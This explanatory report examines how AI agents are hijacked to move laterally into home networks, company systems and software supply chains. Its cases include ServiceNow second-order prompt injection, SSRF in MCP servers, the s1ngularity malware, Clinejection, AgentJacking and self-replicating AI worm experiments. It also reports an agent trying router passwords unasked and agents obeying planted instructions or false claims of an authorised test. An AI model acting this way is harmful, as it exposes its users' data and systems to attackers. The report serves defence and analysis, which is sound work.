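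Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, also runs a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. On the first day of the October 2025 contest in Ireland, contestants used 34 previously unknown flaws in printers, network drives, routers and smart home products, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $520,000 on First Day of Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*. One team needed eight flaws to break into a QNAP router and a QNAP network drive, and won $100,000 (Zero Day Initiative, 2025). Most attackers targeting an ordinary family would probably look for old firmware or a password that nobody had changed rather than put in that much effort.

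### An agent loose in a journalist's home

Will Knight, who writes about AI for WIRED, tried this on his own network in 2026. He used a version of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In this version, the startup Abliteration AI had removed the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A program called CyberStrike guided the model through security tasks.

The agent found about a dozen devices within moments. Anyone on the network could log in to the printer. A networked stereo showed the last song it had played and would accept commands from anyone. Several smart devices needed firmware updates.

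Knight then asked the agent to get into a Linux computer, which had seemed fairly secure when the agent first scanned it. The agent worked out a username and tried some obvious passwords, which failed. Knight told it not to run through a longer list. It then found a login key on his machine, used it to log in to the Linux computer without a password, and began searching for a way to gain administrator rights. Later, when Knight asked it only to look for new machines, it also tried common passwords on the router. He doesn't report that any worked.

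The agent got into the Linux computer with a stored key and didn't need to exploit a flaw, just as a key on the bookkeeper's laptop opened the office file server in the earlier example. A hijacked agent could take over a second computer in the same way even in a household where every device is fully updated.

Knight tested only one home and gives no success rate. More importantly, he chose a model that would not refuse and told it what to attack, so the test did not involve a hijacked agent. He notes that Claude Code and Codex, with their normal safeguards, will do only limited security work, such as helping to set up a firewall. An attacker who hijacked one of those might gain access to the laptop but find that the model would not break into anything else. The attacker could avoid this problem by installing an implant on the laptop and using their own tools from there.

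Some owners give an agent access to their router. Melablog's *Ho chiesto all'Ai di configurare il Router, lo ha fatto* retells an experiment by Iván Linares, who opened his router's settings page in a browser and let Codex work in that tab. With his approval, Codex changed several settings and restarted the router. A hijacked agent in that position would not have to guess the router's password, because the owner would already have logged in. Linares also had a second agent list the devices on his network, including his security camera and a Wi-Fi sensor he had almost forgotten, both of which first looked like intruders.

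### Agents that researchers built to attack

Several research groups have measured how well AI agents can break into household and office devices. The groups built or set up the agents themselves, so the results show what an agent can do once an attacker has put it on a network. The results don't show how easily someone could hijack a person's assistant and make it do the same.

Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *VEXAIoT*, paired an agent that looks for weaknesses with another that exploits them, both using ChatGPT 5.1. They tested the pair on ten kinds of attack against two practice systems. The agents succeeded in 95.0% of 260 runs. Their success rate was 94.5% on IoTGoat, which imitates a badly secured smart device, and 96.7% on Metasploitable2, a general practice target. Most attacks took less than two minutes.

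Those systems are built to be broken into, and their flaws are well documented. Swinea and colleagues also gave the agents the target's address and a description of the available tools. The 95% measures how reliably the agents exploited known weaknesses, so it should not be read as the share of real cameras or printers they would break into.

*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, in which a planning agent directs specialist agents for each phase of an attack and tries another device when an attack on one fails. Lupinacci, who led the 18-model malware test, is a co-author. The paper's stated contributions are the design and a survey of earlier work, so it gives no success rate to compare with VEXAIoT's. The design assumes that a client supplies a list of every device with its model and software version. An intruder would have to compile that list, although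 Knight's agent made a fair start on one very quickly.

#### A worm that chooses its own attacks

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by patching a few flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to devise an attack for each machine it finds. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker devices, such as cameras, send their queries to one of those computers.

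The researchers released the worm on an isolated, simulated company network with 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Guan and colleagues also say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had identified.

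Guan and colleagues gave every machine a common real-world weakness, did not try to hide the worm, and left the network undefended. A home might have no computer that could run the model, although a gaming PC might well be able to. But the worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Household devices that get updates months late, or never, would be vulnerable to the same approach.

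In October 2026, Anthropic ran a smaller test in a setting closer to a home. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated Android devices in a sealed-off network. Only one model, GLM-5.2, reliably completed the whole cycle of finding a device, copying itself there, starting up and moving on. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. The researchers acknowledge that the break-in itself was easy because none of the devices had password protection.

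They also bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model across all of them, which produced well under one word per second. Anthropic expects worms on such hardware to take days to double in number, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes it as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already take over household gadgets and that AI adds speed and scale. He said such a worm could be stopped because people can switch the devices off. That is true of any single box, but only if its owner knows it is infected. Anthropic points to Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

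### One household, three arrangements

A hypothetical family has a laptop, a network drive, a printer, a camera and a router. An attacker has hijacked the family's AI agent, which can run commands on the computer it runs on. In the first arrangement, the agent runs on the laptop and all the devices share one flat network. The second is the same, except that the camera is on the router's guest network, which lets devices use the internet but normally blocks them from reaching the main network. In the third, the agent runs on a spare computer that has its own network and none of the family's passwords.

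| Device | Flat network | Camera on the guest network | Agent on an isolated computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Already compromised | Already compromised | Out of reach |
| Network drive | Open to the attacker if the laptop has a saved login | No change | Out of reach |
| Printer | Reachable, perhaps without a password | No change | Out of reach |
| Camera | Reachable, if it accepts local connections | Not reachable directly, but the laptop may be signed in to its online account | Out of reach, unless the agent has access to its online account |
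| Router | Settings page reachable, behind a password | No change | Settings page normally blocked |

The network drive is the weakest point in the first two arrangements. The laptop connects to it every day, so the attacker can probably open the family's files without breaking into anything. If the backups are on the same drive and the laptop can change them, the attacker can destroy them too.

Knight's agent recommended putting smart speakers and similar gadgets on a guest network. This is good advice against a compromised speaker, which then couldn't reach the computers. It does much less against a compromised laptop, because the things worth stealing are still on the same network as the laptop. The family could move the printer too, but the laptop might then be unable to print.

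The isolated computer changes far more, as long as it really is cut off from the family's other devices. If the family put it on the same guest network as the camera, the agent might be able to reach the camera again, because only some routers keep guest devices apart. An agent with a saved login for the network drive would also need a connection to the drive, which would undo much of the benefit.

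The way the home network is set up doesn't affect what the agent can do through its accounts. If the family connects the agent to the heating, a hijacked agent on the isolated computer can still turn the heating off in January. It would send the command through the manufacturer's servers, as Gemini did with the window.

### The path that nobody has shown

No published case appears to show the full path, in which hidden text hijacks an assistant and the attacker then uses the assistant's computer to break into another device in the home. Researchers have shown the parts separately. Zenity used a poisoned document to get an implant onto a workstation, but went no further. Knight's agent moved from one computer to another, but its owner had told it to. The Gemini attacks used injected text to move things in a real apartment, but did not attack the home network. Oasis Security's attack on OpenClaw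 might have reached paired devices, but it began with a guessed password instead of hidden text.

None of the missing steps looks especially difficult, because once an implant is running on a laptop, the rest is ordinary hacking. Security researchers may feel they would prove little by breaking into a printer as well. Criminals may stop at the laptop because it already holds the owner's email, saved passwords and signed-in bank account. For most of them, the network drive is probably the only other device in the house worth attacking, and its password may already be on the laptop.

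## Company systems reached through the agent's own permissions

Companies connect their agents to far more systems than families do. A single agent may carry information between the support desk, the customer database and the cloud account. In a case of the confused deputy problem, an attacker who misleads the agent can try to use all of those connections.

Schneider describes a simple demonstration by the security company Orca. Administrators attach labels to their cloud servers, for example to record which department uses them. Few would think to protect a label, since it normally does nothing. Orca's researchers put instructions in one. An AI agent working with Prowler, a program that checks cloud accounts for security problems, read the label and used tools outside its assigned job. If such an agent can also change settings, the same method could give an attacker influence over the whole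 account.

### A support ticket as a source of orders

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to track support requests, equipment and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents for particular jobs. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, published a demonstration in which one of these agents used another to leak a confidential ticket. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, ran the demonstration on a ServiceNow installation he had set up.

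Costello used two standard agents. One sorts and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and change many kinds of record. He also created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. Acting as this user, he filed a ticket. In its description, he instructed any agent that read it to copy in the contents of another ticket, which the user had no permission to open, and to find a more capable agent if it couldn't do this itself.

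An administrator then asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket. The sorting agent couldn't change records, so Now Assist brought in the agent that could, and that agent copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. AppOmni calls this "second-order" prompt injection, because the person who starts the agent is not the person who wrote the instructions.

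The attack depended on two default settings. The first gives Now Assist agents the permissions of whoever started the conversation, so the attacker's text took effect with the administrator's rights, although the attacker had almost none. The second puts agents that share a chat channel into one team and lets them find each other. A background component picks the most suitable agent for each task, so the attacker didn't need to know which agents the company had. According to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know that this component exists.

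In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. The role change is more serious because the attacker would then have their own administrator rights and could continue without the agent, even after someone deleted the ticket.

#### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company did not plan to change the product. AppOmni gives no severity score or CVE number for the issue. Costello found the agents' actions alarming because they were "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a software bug (The Hacker News, 2025).

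ServiceNow's position is defensible, since an administrator can switch off everything the attack relied on. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and customers can hardly have accepted a risk from a component they have never heard of. The company's own prompt injection protection was also on throughout the tests and did not stop the attack. A separate problem that Costello found in ServiceNow's agents did get a CVE number. The title of Costello's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* indicates that this problem involved broken authentication, which no vendor could describe as intended.

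Costello's main advice is to make agents ask for approval before they change records or send email. He says the attacks work only when the tools run without approval. An administrator who had asked an agent to sort one ticket would have a fair chance of noticing if it asked to copy text from another. He also recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' tickets can't call on one that edits records. This wouldn't stop the injection, but the attacker could use only that team's tools. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such attacks, though neither measure requires it.

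### Server-side request forgery

In the ServiceNow case, every tool worked as its designers intended. An attacker can get further if a tool itself has a flaw, most commonly server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Many agents have a tool that fetches a document from a web address supplied by the model. In a company, this tool often runs on a server that can also connect to internal databases and administration pages, which outsiders can't reach. If the tool will fetch any address, an attacker who influences the model can make the tool request an internal one. The internal system may well answer, because the request comes from the company's own server. This flaw, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), was familiar in web applications long before AI agents.

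The damage depends partly on whether the attacker can see the system's reply. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes an agent tool that checked only whether an address was correctly formatted, then returned whatever it fetched. If a tool doesn't return the reply, an attacker might only be able to learn that a system exists or trigger some action on it.

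#### Why attackers look for cloud credentials

A program on a rented cloud server usually needs keys to use the company's other cloud services, such as file storage. Storing those keys in a file would be risky, so cloud providers run a small credential service that gives each server temporary keys on request over an internal connection. In its simplest form, the service requires no password, because it treats any request from the server as coming from a program entitled to the keys.

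SSRF breaks that assumption because the attacker can get the fetching tool to request the keys. If the tool returns the reply, the attacker can use the keys from anywhere until they expire. The keys may give access to one folder or to most of the company's cloud account, depending on the server's permissions. The large cloud providers have stricter versions of the service that reject plain web requests, but a company may still be running an older version.

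Schneider gives the example of mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Confluence, a document product, and Jira, a project tracker. It is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. A flaw in how it handled incoming web requests (CVE-2026-27826) let an attacker obtain the server's cloud keys without logging in or influencing a model.

Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, found similar problems when clients hired it to attack their AI systems in 2025. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a chatbot that called a tool with an SSRF flaw. The testers used the flaw to get the key the agent used to look up sensitive service tickets. In another test, they typed a malicious script into a customer's chatbot, which handled it safely. But when they asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log, the software opened the stored script in an automated browser, which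 gave them access to other cloud resources.

#### How common the flaw is

The security company BlueRock found SSRF in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, according to CloudSEK, but the figure doesn't show how many of those servers could reach anything valuable. SC Media reports an SSRF flaw, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, in the MCP server for Grafana, a well-known tool for monitoring computer systems. Grafana fixed the flaw in August 2026. It also fixed a weakness that let someone without a login use the server's tools by making up a session number.

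Developers can fix SSRF completely, but a simple list of forbidden addresses is not enough. An attacker can give the tool a permitted address that redirects to an internal one, or use DNS rebinding to switch the address after the check. The tool therefore has to check the IP address when it connects, and again after every redirect.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, thinks SSRF is most dangerous when several agents work together. Many companies use MCP to connect agents to tools and another standard, such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), to let agents delegate work to each other. The designers of each standard assumed it would operate alone, so an attacker could get in through one and exploit the trust the agent has under another. Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) presents this as a new class of attack. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues,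 in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), likewise consider the security of these standards understudied.

Mohiuddin set out the steps in June in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The proposal, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), lists his surname as Syed. An agent first reads a hidden instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal system. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which trusts its requests. The second agent may then deal with an outside service in the first agent's name. The last agent thus receives, as routine work, an instruction it would have refused from an unknown source. The experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues on requests between agents give some reason to think this could work.

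#### The flaws that companies fixed

In October 2026 Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws he had reported in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. None of the flaws is known to have led to an attack.

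The Google flaw (CVE-2026-14540) was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query a company's data. The tool followed redirects without checking where they led. Google rated the flaw 8.0 and credited Mohiuddin. Its fix blocks DNS rebinding and lets the operator list allowed and forbidden addresses.

At JPMorgan, the flaw was in a server that searches documentation. One of its two tools for fetching content accepted only approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that didn't fetch addresses supplied by the caller, so the adaptation introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin describes it as medium severity and says JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix. Weaviate's fix limits one of its modules to Google's own servers.

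The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* also lists the security company Rapid7, which in September fixed a flaw rated only 2.7. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers have unresolved problems, including one that handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

#### What the fixes confirm

Mohiuddin predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no code in common would make the same mistake, and he regards the fixes as confirmation. They show that the mistake recurs, including in organisations with large security teams. But SSRF also occurs in web software unrelated to AI, so a determined researcher would probably have found several cases even if agents were no more prone to it than other software.

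Each fix also removed a flaw in only one server, a single link in the chain that Mohiuddin describes, so the fixes confirm less than the name "protocol pivoting" suggests. The Russian report presents the cases as demonstrations of agents passing malicious commands to each other. But in NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Google accepts that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw and doesn't mention a second agent. By June, Syed had tested his scanning program only on servers built for the purpose and had left tests on working systems for later.

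Google's score is also a poor guide to the danger for neighbouring systems. It combines separate ratings for harm to the flawed program and harm to other systems. Google rated the harm to the Toolbox's own data as high and every effect elsewhere as "none", although an attacker would mainly use the flaw to reach other systems. A company deciding how urgently to update should look at what its own Toolbox server can connect to.

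### Internal code sent to an approved site

Mandiant's case comes from a real company, though it was again a test the company had commissioned. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an internal assistant that managed the client's code repositories and the automated systems that build and release its software. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub account they controlled.

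The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to that account. The company restricted which sites the assistant could contact but allowed GitHub because developers need it. The testers supplied a key of their own, but they didn't have to steal one to the company's code because the assistant already had access.

To stop this, the company would have had to control which GitHub accounts the assistant could write to, as well as which sites it could visit. Many network filters can't distinguish between accounts on the same site. Mandiant does not name the client or give a severity score, and there was no product flaw for a vendor to fix.

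The testers dealt with the assistant directly. To do the same, a real attacker would first have needed access to an internal tool, perhaps as a disgruntled employee or with an employee's stolen login. Hidden text in a document might also have worked, but the assistant could have been less likely to accept a document's claim that a security test was under way.

ForcedLeak, a demonstration attack on the sales software company Salesforce, shows that an outsider can also get data out through an approved site. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), the attack began with hidden instructions entered in a web form for potential customers. The form's contents went into the sales database. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the instructions made it look up sensitive records and send them out in the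 address of an image on a site that Salesforce's software still trusted.

### Whether this is a new kind of lateral movement

Schneider treats these attacks as a separate category. He acknowledges the objection that they look like ordinary identity abuse, since the agent has an account and uses it to reach other systems. He answers that an identity thief obtains a password or token and uses it, whereas here the attacker influences the decision about how to use the credentials without ever touching them.

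According to the Russian report, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec takes a different view of Mohiuddin's work and regards protocol pivoting as essentially a variety of prompt injection. Mandiant doesn't address the dispute, but its general verdict on AI systems, "what is old is new again", gives some support to people who doubt that new categories are needed.

The cases fit these descriptions unevenly.

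| Case | Did the attacker get company credentials? | Did someone have to mislead a model? | What did the attacker reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | No, but one version gave them administrator rights | Yes | Other users' records on the same platform |
| SSRF flaws reported by Mohiuddin | Possibly, if the server could obtain cloud keys | Not always | Potentially, other internal systems |
| Mandiant's repository test | No, they supplied their own token | Yes | Internal code, which they received outside the company |

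Schneider's description fits the ServiceNow and Mandiant cases well, because in both the attacker got what they wanted through an account they never logged in to. But neither is a very good example of lateral movement, which by MITRE's definition requires entering and controlling remote systems. Costello's attack stayed within ServiceNow unless it sent email. Mandiant's testers took data out of the company without gaining control of another machine, which is closer to data theft. Orca's demonstration fits Schneider's idea better, because text in a server's label influenced an agent with access to other parts of the cloud account.

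The SSRF flaws offer a way into other internal systems, but they fit Schneider's description worst. An attacker who obtains cloud keys through the mcp-atlassian flaw has touched the credentials, and everything they do with those keys is conventional identity abuse. Schneider includes this flaw as an example of an agent's connections serving as a bridge, but it seems better described as credential theft through a badly written tool.

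Vervier is right about how Mohiuddin's chain begins, and prompt injection explains almost all of the ServiceNow case. But it doesn't explain why a server would fetch an internal address. Even if the model never follows a malicious instruction, the server still has that flaw, and anyone else who can call the tool may be able to exploit it.

The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes a group of flaws reported in August 2026. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found that some agent software would run a tool without checking that the model had called it. In Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service, a logged-in user could send a message formatted like a tool call from the model, and the service would carry it out. Several of the attacks worked without the model running at all. Amazon gave its flaw a severity score of 8.6 and fixed the service by 31 July.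 Google and the web development company Vercel also released fixes. The attacks required different conditions, and Vercel's flaws could be exploited only if hostile code was already running in the agent's sandbox. In every case, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed.

An attacker can misuse an agent's permissions through prompt injection or through a flaw in the surrounding software. Schneider's category usefully describes what happens afterwards, when the attacker acts through someone else's connections. The idea goes back to Hardy's compiler, but an ordinary company may now have dozens of such deputies, each taking instructions in plain language.

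#### What defenders would do differently

The choice of label matters most when a company responds to an attack. After a password theft, a security team resets the password and looks for logins from unfamiliar places. This would achieve very little in the ServiceNow case, because the administrator's login was genuine and, if the ticket stayed in place, the attack could work again the next time an agent read it. The team would have to remove the planted text, cut back the agent's tools and check for changes the agent had made, such as new administrator roles.

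To fix an SSRF flaw, the team has to update the server. It also has to replace any keys the server could have obtained, because copies may already be outside the company. Deleting the malicious text would leave the flaw open to the next attacker.

A company that treats the whole problem as prompt injection may spend its money on filters that inspect text. ServiceNow's filter didn't stop Costello, and no such filter would have detected the attacks that bypassed the model. If the company instead treats it all as identity abuse, the usual monitoring for strange account behavior may miss an attack, because an agent's account is supposed to read and write in many systems.

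Schneider recommends logging the source of the text that prompted each action, the tool the agent used and any changes it made elsewhere. In the ServiceNow case, an ordinary log might record only that an administrator's session had edited a ticket. The log Schneider recommends would also record that the agent had just read instructions from a user with almost no rights. Costello found that comparing the original task with the tools the agent used generally reveals the problem fairly quickly, since sorting a ticket shouldn't involve copying another one. Schneider therefore goes too far in saying that such an attack looks identical to normal behaviour.

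The strongest practical argument for Schneider's view is that identity reviews normally check whether an account needs each permission separately, while an agent becomes dangerous through combinations of permissions, such as reading text from strangers, seeing confidential data and sending messages out. Help Net Security reports that the security company Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Half of the servers that could communicate with the outside also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. Mandiant's client could have reviewed its assistant's access to internal code and its access to GitHub separately, and had a good reason to approve both.

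## Developers' agents used in software supply chain attacks

An attacker can also get into a company through its software developers. A developer's computer usually holds keys to the company's source code and cloud accounts. Some developers also have a publishing token, which lets them release new versions of a package, a ready-made piece of software that other programmers build into their own. Most JavaScript packages come from a public registry called npm. A package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, so an attacker who steals one publishing token may be able to run code on thousands of other computers. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust.

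Malware already on a developer's computer can send instructions to an AI agent it finds there. An attacker can also trick an agent into installing the malware. A model that resists hidden instructions may prevent the installation, but it offers much less protection against malware that is already running.

### s1ngularity: malware that used the victims' agents

On 26 August 2025 an attacker released tampered versions of Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript programs. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The attacker had stolen an npm publishing token through a flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs. Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity reported the next day that the tampered versions had stayed available for just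 over five hours.

The install script in these versions collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with settings that often contain other passwords and keys. It then used the victim's GitHub account to publish them in a public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name. The attacker needed no server to receive the secrets, but anyone could read them.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes three phases of damage. In the first, secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users were published, including over 2,000 that researchers verified. In the second, the attacker used GitHub tokens stolen from developers' computers to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In the third, which began on 31 August, the attacker used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single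 organisation.

Victims were slow to cancel those keys. More than a day after GitHub took down the first repositories, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Wiz also found that over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid when it published its analysis, and any of them might have let an attacker tamper with another package. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known the attack affected them.

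#### How the agents performed

The install script also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and prompted it to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then uploaded the files itself. Because the malware ran under the user's account, it could prompt the agent directly, unlike in an indirect prompt injection attack.

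Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to "living off the land", an older practice of attacking with trusted programs already on a computer. Wiz suggests that using an agent made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also gave it more ways to fail.

The agent searches often failed. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents, usually Claude, and some of those agents had no credit left or no working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because its default settings confined it to the project folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

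The attacker rewrote the request twice during the attack. The second version told the agent it was carrying out an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. A similar claim had worked for Mandiant's testers on a company's internal assistant, so the effect of such claims evidently depends on the model and the setting. Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026) adds that the malware had to wait for the agents, which could take a long time to finish.

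Overall, the agents helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files taken this way and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, most of them keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The attacker had asked for cryptocurrency wallets in the first version of the request, but Wiz saw no sign that any were stolen.

The script's ordinary code did far more damage than the agents did. That may change because agents have become much better at long searches since August 2025. Newer models may also refuse more reliably, but the malware only prompted the agents to list files, a request that is hard to distinguish from a normal one.

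### Clinejection: from a bug report to a software release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a workflow in which Claude sorted bug reports filed on GitHub. Claude could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by filing a report. The workflow inserted the report's title directly into Claude's prompt, which let strangers write part of Claude's instructions.

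The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tested it on a copy of the project, using his own key for Claude. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in the title and installed a package. The package's install script then ran automatically, before Claude could inspect it.

This would not have given an attacker much immediately, because the bug-sorting workflow could not change Cline's code or publish releases. But it shared a cache with the workflow that released Cline's nightly test version. GitHub stores downloaded components in the cache so that later jobs run faster. An attacker could replace some of them and wait for the nightly workflow to load the altered ones. The nightly workflow's publishing keys also worked for Cline's normal releases.

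Khan reports reproducing only the first step on his copy. For the rest of the chain, he relied on his earlier research, for which he had built and published a tool that alters GitHub caches. The chain needs Claude only at the start. It is a clear example of lateral movement, although it passes between automated jobs and may never touch an office network.

#### Which steps were research

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. After three more attempts to get Cline's attention failed, he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

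The intrusion seems to have begun before Khan's post. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the post, but that is when the unauthorised release appeared. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report from an archive of GitHub activity. Someone had filed it on 28 January, with a title copied from Khan's tests. Khan later confirmed to Bargury that he had run those tests in a public repository. He had avoided testing on Cline's own systems, but anyone watching his account could see how the attack worked.

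| Date in 2026 | What happened | Research or attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 January | Khan reports the flaw and tests it on a public copy of the project | Research |
| 28 January | An unknown person files a bug report with instructions in its title in Cline's real project | Attack |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache | Probably attack |
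| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the workflows and starts replacing its keys | Disclosure and repair |
| 17 February | Someone uses a compromised npm token to release Cline 2.3.0 | Attack |

The evidence linking the bug report to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Khan thought the bug-sorting workflow was the most obvious way in, but could not be sure the intruder had used it. Bargury is more confident that the intruder did, although the intruder had deleted the scripts that would have shown exactly what ran.

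#### What the release installed

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the attack, Rizwan (2026) reports that version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool differed from the previous version only in its version number and an install script that downloaded OpenClaw. Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. The attack did not affect Cline's add-ons for code editors.

The installation did not start OpenClaw's gateway, so a researcher at Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Rizwan says that OpenClaw posed no security risk to these users. That is fair because nobody had started the program, but the same install script could have delivered an implant.

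Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. Neither Khan nor Rizwan says how many machines received OpenClaw, but the number was probably lower than the download count, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

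Cline could have prevented the release. When it replaced its keys on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its keys. Its staff had relied on a management page that did not list the exposed token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now ties each release to a particular workflow run.

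Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point. The package they chose was harmless, and the same account had recently tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. This is plausible, but the intruder still used a stolen key to put software on strangers' computers, which is an attack whatever the motive. Rizwan concluded that giving Claude a command line in that workflow was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

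### AgentJacking: false error reports

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed that an attacker could use error reports in much the same way. Many websites and apps send crash reports to a service called Sentry. The reports often come from visitors who haven't logged in, so Sentry accepts them from anyone who has the site's public key. The key is normally visible in the website's code, and Sentry's documentation describes this as safe.

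Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an error report with an added section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The advice was to run a diagnostic npm package that Tenet controlled. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the latest errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the package with the developer's permissions. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), the attack worked against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex on Windows, Macs and in automated cloud workflows.

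Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would have let it submit such reports. Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests, and that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data.

The 2,388 figure counts organisations that would accept a false report, whether or not anyone there used an agent to read it. Dividing 100 by 2,388 (about 4%) therefore doesn't give the share of organisations that were vulnerable. The 85% is little help in estimating how often a developer would ask an agent to look at the planted error.

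#### Testing on live companies

Tenet calls its work "controlled testing", whereas Kaspersky says it differed from an attack only in intent. It is unclear whether the companies agreed to take part. Propelex, which also covered the study, describes them as "consenting", but Kaspersky describes a global test in which agents at real companies responded to the researchers' server. Without better evidence, it seems doubtful that more than 100 companies consented.

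The package did no known damage, but a company would have good reason to object to a stranger's program checking for its keys. Kaspersky says that the package only contacted the researchers' server and took no sensitive data. Propelex reports that it also confirmed access to cloud keys, npm tokens and other credentials. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* says that Tenet labelled the package's traffic as responsible disclosure and collected limited information about each machine, without stealing the secrets themselves.

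Unlike a laboratory test, a live test shows that the attack works despite the approval settings and security software that companies actually use. But a mistake in the package could have damaged someone's work, and a security team that noticed the connection would have had to treat it as a break-in. Tenet also had a commercial interest in a striking result. A test on a smaller group of companies that had clearly agreed to it would have provided nearly as much evidence.

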